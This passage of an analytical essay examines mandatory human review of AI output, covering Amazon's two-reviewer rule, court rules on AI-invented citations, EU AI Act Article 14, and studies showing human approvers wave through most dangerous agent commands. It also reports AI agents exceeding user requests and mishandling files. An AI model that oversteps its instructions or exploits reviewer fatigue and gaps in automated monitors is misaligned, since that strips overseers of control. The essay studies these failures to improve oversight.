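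Amazon's denial that it had a special rule for AI-assisted changes is consistent with the reset, which covered critical changes however an engineer had written them. Someone using an AI tool on one of the 335 systems would still have needed the extra approval. How much AI contributed to the outages is less clear. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But a document that lists AI-assisted changes as one factor in several months of incidents doesn't show that AI-written code brought the site down in March.

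A second reviewer might not have prevented either of the failures whose causes are known. In the wiki incident, the engineer had already read the AI tool's advice and decided to follow it. Another engineer would have caught the error only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Correcting the wiki addresses that fault more directly, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. On 5 March, according to the documents that NDTV describes, somebody released a change without using the formal documentation and approval process. Adding a reviewer would not stop a change that nobody submits for review, although an automatic block might.

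This was also the second time in a few months that the company had responded to an incident by adding reviewers. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a failure in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, its cloud-computing division. It attributed the failure to wrongly configured permissions, which could have caused the same trouble with any tool or none. It also said that the event did not have a big impact and that it added the safeguards to learn from experience. That is a reasonable response to a small failure, but a company that adds a check after every one will add many checks. The cloud and retail rules cover different divisions, so probably few engineers had to follow both.

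There is no sign that Amazon hired anyone to do the extra reviews. It had laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, Roytburg reports, though it isn't clear how many of them had worked on the 335 systems. AI tools were also letting the remaining engineers release more code. Suppose a team used to make 40 changes a week, and each took one colleague half an hour to review, for a total of 20 hours. If AI doubles the number of changes and a new rule requires two reviewers for each, the team needs 80 hours of reviewing a week.

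The 90 days, counted from the meeting, ended on about 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it then dropped the second reviewer, extended the measure or made it permanent. Treadwell had promised to work on more durable safeguards in the meantime, some rule-based and some AI-based. If those were ready by June, the engineers could have stopped the extra reviews without going back to the arrangements that failed in March. An October memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), acknowledged that some teams had been measuring themselves by how many code changes and reviews they completed. The memo calls such measures deeply flawed, though it adds that they have matched the results Amazon cares about fairly well so far. Giving teams credit for the number of reviews they complete gives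 them an obvious reason to review quickly.

### Judges and invented citations

The courts' rules began with a lawsuit against an airline, *Mata v. Avianca*. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited several cases ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and made misleading statements to the court.

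Castel could do this under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which already made lawyers who sign a document responsible for making reasonable inquiries into the law it relies on. Some judges added their own rules anyway, the earliest before Castel had ruled. In May 2023, days after newspapers reported the invented cases, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas told everyone filing in his court to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document or that a human being had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

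Other courts chose differently. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. At the Court of International Trade, Judge Stephen Vaden required them to name the program, mark the passages it had drafted and certify that they had not given it confidential information. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio banned AI from filings. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring certification in all its cases but decided against it. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single firm. It also suspended the lawyers involved for six months, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

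A lawyer who appears before several of these judges has to find out which of them want a disclosure, which want a certificate and which forbid generative AI, and also has to know which products contain it. In one 2026 appeal, a lawyer's errors came from CoCounsel, an AI research tool sold by the owner of Westlaw, one of the two main American legal databases.

Florida's Supreme Court avoided this problem in May 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the court's amended rules require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether a citation came from a chatbot, a colleague or the lawyer's memory. It is specific enough to follow because a lawyer can look up each case and read the relevant page.

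The lookup is not quite foolproof. Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as an example, and Westlaw and Lexis both at first copied its full text into their collections. For a few days, a lawyer who searched for the fake case might have found it. The companies then replaced the text with an image and added warnings.

Lawyers were already expected to do most of this checking. A certificate takes only a minute to sign, and it may remind a hurried lawyer to check. It also makes it harder to plead ignorance later. But a lawyer willing to file citations without reading them may also sign a certificate without checking, as the second fitter at the bus depot signed the form without picking up the torque wrench.

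### Why the rising count proves little

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions from around the world in December 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries. Vaquill AI counted the ones that involve lawyers:

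| Year | American entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

The number of entries added each year is rising steeply. At the current pace, 2026 would end with about 460 entries involving lawyers, more than twice the number for 2025. This increase does not necessarily mean that the judges' orders have failed.

The number of decisions depends on more than how carefully people check their citations. If $N$ is the number of filings that someone prepares with AI, $e$ is the share that contain invented material and $d$ is the share of those that a court catches and writes about, the expected count is

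$$C = N \times e \times d$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 1 per cent contain a fake citation, and courts catch a tenth of these, which leads to 100 decisions. The next year, lawyers prepare 300,000 such filings, and a new order cuts the error rate to 0.5 per cent. Courts now catch a fifth of the fake citations, because opposing lawyers and clerks have learned what to look for. The number of decisions triples to 300, even though the order halved the error rate.

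Both $N$ and $d$ have probably grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96 per cent of law students working at firms over the summer used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year before. Charlotin has built an automatic checker that detects invented references, and companies sell similar tools. UNC Law Library points out that the known cases are only those where somebody got caught and the court reported it. Charlotin also cautions that the database doesn't attempt to track every fake citation.

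The database also combines courts that have an order with courts that don't. A useful test would take random samples of filings from similar courts with and without an order, check every citation and compare the error rates. Without such a test, the count can't show that the orders work, either. It does show that the problem has become a burden for the courts. Judges complained to Bloomberg Government that fake citations distract them from the substance of their cases, so part of the work of checking has fallen on the people the orders were supposed to help.

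### A requirement written in advance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act did not follow any single accident. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and it became law in 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses whether someone can repay a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts.

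The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
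- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Under most of Article 14, an overseer may watch the system at work and step in when something looks wrong. This is looser than strict human review, in which a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule where it would be disproportionate.

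The drafters were not reacting to a particular failure, so they had time to think about training and authority as well as the duty itself. Investigators who add a check after an accident often don't do this. But the Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, and it is vague about what the overseer should look for. Someone overseeing recruitment software has to recognise an "anomaly" in a ranking of 400 strangers, which is a less clearly defined task than a Florida lawyer's duty to establish whether a case exists.

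Article 14 does not apply yet, so it is too early to tell whether it works. It was due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed this that year, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. It will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The table compares it with the requirements that followed failures.

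| Requirement | What it followed | Older rules already in force | Extra staff | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's two reviewers | The outages of March 2026 | An approval process, which somebody bypassed | None reported | After 90 days, but the outcome is unclear |
| Individual judges' orders on AI | The invented cases in *Mata* | Rule 11 | None; lawyers find the time | None, unless the judge withdraws the order |
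| Florida's verification rule | A growing number of false citations | Lawyers' duty not to mislead a court | None; lawyers find the time | None |
| The Ninth Circuit's certification | One firm's own filings | Lawyers' duty not to mislead a court | None; the firm finds the time | After two years |
| Article 14 | No single incident | EU limits on fully automated decisions, in force since 2018 | Trained overseers, but no minimum number | None, though the Commission must review the Act |

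All five rules were added to older ones without replacing any. Two of the four that followed a failure have an end date, which is unusual for post-incident rules. Of those two, the Ninth Circuit's is easier to defend because it applies only to the firm that caused the problem.

### The argument for making review compulsory

Supporters of compulsory review can point out that an AI system may give wrong advice with complete confidence, while a person who knows the business may notice the problem. A mistake is also much easier to correct before it reaches millions of customers. Wharton's essay recommends senior review only for AI-assisted changes that affect critical things such as revenue or legal compliance. The essay relies partly on how badly AI models did in tests of realistic programming early in 2026. That reason for review gets weaker as the models improve, but a single bad change can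 still damage a large shop.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth the cost if that damage is great enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each change to a critical system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a 50 million dollar outage, and that a second review takes 50 dollars of an engineer's time. Without the review, the expected loss is 500 dollars per change. A reviewer who catches only one dangerous change in five reduces that loss by 100 dollars, twice the cost of the review.

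The sum assumes that people work just as carefully when they know that somebody will check after them. Some Norwegian train drivers did not, once they had automatic brakes. If the prospect of a review makes engineers careless, so that the share of dangerous changes rises by a fraction $x$, a reviewer who catches a fifth of them reduces the number that get through only when

$$0.8\,(1+x) < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 0.25$$

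So if engineers made dangerous changes 25 per cent more often because they relied on the reviewer, the review would prevent nothing and would still cost 50 dollars each time.

### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all, which would be a problem even if some reviewers did well.

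Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that predicts which claimants are committing fraud, and critics show that it is often wrong. The office can answer that an official will make every final decision. The critics' evidence then seems to matter less, so the office buys the software. When the software flags an innocent family and an official approves the accusation, the office and the vendor can blame the official, even though the official neither chose the software nor could see how it worked.

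Courts have reasoned similarly. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had consulted a commercial program's estimate of his risk of reoffending, and that the vendor kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such estimates, partly because a score could not by itself determine the sentence and the judge still made the final decision. The court required a written warning about the program's limitations but did not make the vendor disclose its method.

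Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan. This would prevent some bad purchases, but it would take time, and an agency under pressure could turn the justification into another long document that nobody reads.

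His objection is strongest where a system can't be used without human oversight, as will be the case under Article 14. The Act also requires high-risk systems to meet other conditions, including standards for accuracy and data quality, so a company can't comply just by appointing an overseer. The objection is weaker against Florida's rule, because lawyers were using AI before any court made a rule about it, and verifying a citation doesn't legitimize the chatbot that produced it. The objection applies partly to Amazon's two reviewers. The company was going to use AI coding tools anyway, but the reassurance of an extra check might make improving them seem less urgent.

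Some who accept that reviewers are unreliable still want to keep them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) argues that the law should treat overseers as democracies treat officials, assuming that some will be incompetent or have bad incentives and designing institutions accordingly. Laux's principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having more than one person decide. These protect against bad overseers but do less about Green's complaint that oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to accept. Several would also require more staff.

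Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn, much as Green does, that an organisation can keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to examine what its AI recommends. They would keep review but vary it by risk, letting low-risk actions go ahead automatically, having a person confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence laid out, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. This would save reviewers' time for the actions that most need it, if somebody sorts the actions correctly. They also want people in high-stakes work to explain their decisions in their own words, which might make them think but would add another requirement. Their article synthesises other people's research and doesn't test the scheme.

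In June 2026, three months after Amazon's retail division began asking for two reviewers, Eric Brandwine of Amazon's security division said that people who repeatedly approve or reject an AI agent's actions soon do the job badly. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he prefers "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity, logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is responsible for the result, even if they didn't approve every step. Fixed limits also prevent an agent from taking certain destructive actions.

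Brandwine was talking about a stream of small approvals, so he did not necessarily disagree with the retail division about major changes to 335 systems. His alternative takes much less of people's time, which is attractive to a company that wants to use many agents. The limits on what an agent may do could prevent harm whether or not anyone is watching. Naming a responsible person is more doubtful, because it doesn't help that person notice an error. It could also reproduce the unfairness that Green described, by blaming an employee for something the agent did while nobody was looking.

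Amazon may already have some of the evidence Green wants. If it kept good records during the 90 days, it could count the dangerous changes that the second reviewer stopped after the first had approved them, and compare the hours spent on second reviews with the cost of an outage.

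## Whether human reviewers can do the reviews required

Amazon's records could also show how long each second reviewer spent on a change, which matters as much as whether anybody signed. At the bus depot, two new rules made the work too long to finish within the shift. But a single review rule can become impossible to follow even if nobody adds another, because the amount of reviewing depends on how much the AI system produces.

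### Six hundred letters a day

In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI system to draft letters about customers' claims, and a person must check each letter before it goes out. The check takes four minutes, because the reviewer has to open the customer's file and compare it with the letter. While the system drafts 100 letters a day, the checks take six hours and 40 minutes, and one reviewer with an eight-hour day can do them all. Then the insurer lets the system handle more kinds of claim, and it drafts 600 letters a day. The checks now take

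$$600 \times 4 \text{ minutes} = 2{,}400 \text{ minutes} = 40 \text{ hours}$$

Reviewer capacity, the number of items a reviewer can examine properly in a given time, is still 120 letters a day. If one reviewer has to approve all 600, each letter gets 48 seconds. If the insurer responds to a bad letter by requiring a second signature, much as Amazon did for its critical systems, the checks take 80 hours a day, which requires ten full-time reviewers.

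The lone reviewer could read 120 letters properly and sign the other 480 unread, which would catch about a fifth of the errors at best. Or the reviewer could glance at all 600, which might catch a misspelt name but not a wrong payment, because there is no time to open the files. This is a nominal review, one recorded as done that could not have caught a serious error. Either way, the insurer's records would list 600 approved letters, just as they would if five people had checked them properly.

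The number of applications can rise faster than a patent office can add examiners. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. It also cites research which found that after a promotion that cuts their hours per application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and fewer of those patents are valid.

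### What Anthropic found about approval requests

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve many of these commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, and justified the change with data on how people had answered the requests.

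Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 per cent. A careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if 97 requests in a hundred were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

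Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole piece of work. They rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they read them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, and they have less reason to object to a command that carries out a plan they have already approved.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

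Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own company's code because they had less to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Anthropic does not explain how it decided when each tester would see the command. People who click quickly get through more requests, so they may have been more common among the testers who saw it late. In any case, tiredness can't be the main problem, because testers near the start of a session approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands.

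One reason may be that the requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Some cases had both problems. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, observe that most requests in commercial products consist of the raw command on a single line. More time would not help a reviewer who sees only that. Four minutes are enough at the insurer because the reviewer can open the customer's file.

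People can do better in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant, one at a time. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, and participants refused about 60 per cent of those. The requests were few and plainly worded, and more than a third of the actions overstepped, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command in a whole session. The two refusal rates are not directly comparable, though, because buying a lounge pass poses little danger and some participants may have wanted one.

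Software developers describe themselves as fairly careful when approving AI agents' requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work with agents and surveyed 115 more, recruited mostly through professional contacts and social media. Of the 107 who answered the questions about approval, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

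More than three-quarters of the developers said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That would be a sensible way to ration attention, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, so this doesn't show that the developers misjudged their own behaviour. Still, it suggests that an organisation should not rely on what reviewers say about how careful they are.

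According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the requests switched off. Users can skip the reviews openly by changing a setting, so Anthropic can count how often they do. The bus depot can't count skipped battery inspections, because a fitter who skips one has to sign a false record.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse with every request, asking for more approvals could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, a screening program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. A dangerous action can get through either because the program scored it too low or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so the program misses fewer dangerous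 actions but the reviewer mistakenly approves more of them.

The model assumes that the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches depends on $\ell$, the number of reviews so far:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If $C$ is 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 50. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request, from 98 per cent at the 51st to 20 per cent at the 90th, and stays at 20 per cent after that.

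As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. If the program sends the reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all eight. If it sends all 200 in random order, the reviewer catches only about five, so the extra 150 reviews let about three more dangerous actions through.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions with three levels of reviewer capacity.

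| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The screening program's scores are real measurements. Turan labelled the 125 actions by hand, chose many of them to be difficult, and recorded how an AI model scored the less obvious ones. Turan also had AI models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and found that the three agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Human reviewers are represented only by the formula. Turan says that the harm from too much review follows from the assumed fatigue, and proposes a study of real people to measure it.

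The percentages in the table therefore don't show how much an organisation should review. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The reviewer in the study makes no mistakes at first, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic, and never recovers by taking a break.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of whether reviewing more actions means catching fewer dangerous ones. If the reviewer in the 200-action example catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, a reviewer who sees only the 50 selected actions catches 1.4 of the ten dangerous ones, and a reviewer who sees all 200 catches 0.8. More review still makes the result worse, though both reviewers miss more than eight of the ten.

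The order of the requests also matters. In Turan's model, an extra request does harm only if it comes before a dangerous one. A reviewer who saw the 50 selected actions first and the other 150 afterwards would catch 8.6 of the ten on average, slightly more than if the other 150 had never arrived. A patent office with a pile of applications could start with the riskiest, but someone supervising a coding agent can't reorder the requests, because they arrive one at a time while the agent waits for an answer.

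### Limiting what enters review

Naito proposes to protect reviewers by limiting the work that reaches them. The proposal starts from the same condition as the insurer's sum. If $V$ is the number of items, $L$ the time each one needs and $C$ now stands for the reviewers' total time, proper review is possible only when

$$V \times L \leq C$$

When the load $V \times L$ grows by a fixed percentage each year and the staff does not grow, the load eventually exceeds the limit however much spare time the reviewers had at first. If it grows at a rate $g$ and the office starts with $s$ times the capacity it needs, this happens after

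$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

If an office has twice the capacity it needs and its load grows 30 per cent a year, it runs out of capacity after 2.6 years. Doubling the staff at the start adds another 2.6 years. Doubling it again adds the same 2.6 years but requires twice as many new people. Hiring solves the problem permanently only if the staff grows as fast as the load, so Naito concentrates on the load.

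The proposal is for institutions that anybody can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and has three parts:

- The institution estimates how long each submission will take to review by counting things such as its pages, claims and references. Nobody has to judge its content.
- It caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. Whatever they don't finish waits until the next week.
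- Anyone who sends in an unusually long submission, or more than their allowance, has to give up some of their own time for each one.

Naito's example of the third part is a two-hour wait, or longer for heavier submissions, at an office that checks the person's identity. A fee would be simpler, but rich applicants could easily pay it. Naito uses waiting only to show that such a system is possible and does not recommend it as it stands.

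The cap has an advantage over the insurer's arrangement because it makes overload visible. When an office falls behind because it keeps every review thorough, managers, applicants and politicians can all see the queue grow. If it kept up by reviewing less thoroughly, its records would show no problem until something went wrong, as with the Army companies that reported training they had no time to do.

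Naito ran a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumptions about growth, staffing and how quickly applicants learn to get round the counting. In the median case, overload began in year eight with the full system and in year five with stronger review alone. If applicants made the counting useless within about six years, the system lost its advantage in most cases. Even with the system, reviewers in the median case could not handle half the work arriving in year ten, against 82 per cent without it. No institution has tried the design, and the results depend on the ranges Naito assumed.

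Some institutions have tried limiting how much people can submit. In 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. This kind of limit doesn't cap the total, since more people may submit, and Naito expects people to make each submission longer when they are allowed fewer. Limits can also be challenged in court. The United States patent office adopted a limit on the number of claims in an application in 2007, but withdrew it in 2009 after such a challenge.

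### Comparing the remedies

An insurer controls its own AI system, so it has more choices than a patent office. The table shows four remedies applied to the insurer's 600 letters.

| Choice | Reviewer hours a day | What happens to the letters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | Each gets 48 seconds |
| More reviewers | 40 | Five people give each letter four minutes |
| Fewer, larger decisions | 8 | A reviewer spends 16 minutes on each of 30 groups of similar letters |
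| A limit on output | 8 | The system drafts only 120 letters |
| An automated check | 8 | A reviewer reads the 120 letters that the check flags |

Hiring four more reviewers is the only remedy in the table that lets the insurer follow the original rule and still send all 600 letters. If the volume stays steady and errors are expensive, it may well be the best choice. But if the volume grew 30 per cent a year, the insurer would need 19 reviewers after five years and 69 after ten. Output can also rise much faster than a company can hire. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its concerns about groups of AI agents.

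Adding reviewers to check the same item helps less than one might expect. If one reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, two working independently would catch about 25 per cent. Matching the 89 per cent that Anthropic reports for its automated check would take about 15 reviewers, and more in practice, since a command that misleads one person will probably mislead others. Better conditions for reviewers might help more than adding reviewers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI also weakens the skills reviewers need, and that developers should treat reviewers' needs as no less important than what the agents can do. They propose ways to support reviewers' judgment and maintain their skills, but this is a position paper and doesn't test those measures.

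Giving reviewers larger decisions makes better use of their time, if people read plans more closely than single commands. But someone who approves a plan has not approved every step, and the plan may not include the harmful step. At the insurer, a reviewer who approves 20 similar letters together could miss the one with the wrong payment.

Yan tested another way to reduce the number of decisions. A second group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They answered 10.9 approval requests on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked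 about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. Sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, too short to show whether fewer requests would keep people alert through a working day.

A limit on output is the surest way to make the review rule possible to follow, because the insurer can set it at exactly what the reviewer can handle. But the AI would then write 480 fewer letters a day, and customers would have to wait for them or staff would have to write them. A company that bought an AI system to save time is unlikely to accept that for long, and a late letter about an insurance claim can do harm too. In a patent office or a court, limits are hardest on people with few other options. Naito acknowledges that waiting in person would be especially hard on applicants who are disabled, poor or far from an office.

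Automated checks save the most human time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old arrangement, but with the automated check the agent stopped to ask a person three times.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which of the two to use, though, so the difference may partly reflect who they were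 and what they were working on.

An automated check will also sometimes miss a dangerous action, and nobody may be watching when it does. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11 per cent of commands that the check would have let through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A person who sees three requests a day instead of 720 might read them carefully or might have lost the habit of looking. The experiment can't show which, because its testers had to answer every request.

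An automated check also doesn't reduce the workload of the insurer's reviewer while the rule still requires a person to check every letter. The reviewer would still have to sign all 600 letters, and would have more reason to sign them without reading them. To save any time, the insurer would have to rewrite the rule so that people check only the letters the system flags, and a manager would have to take responsibility for dropping the other 480 reviews.
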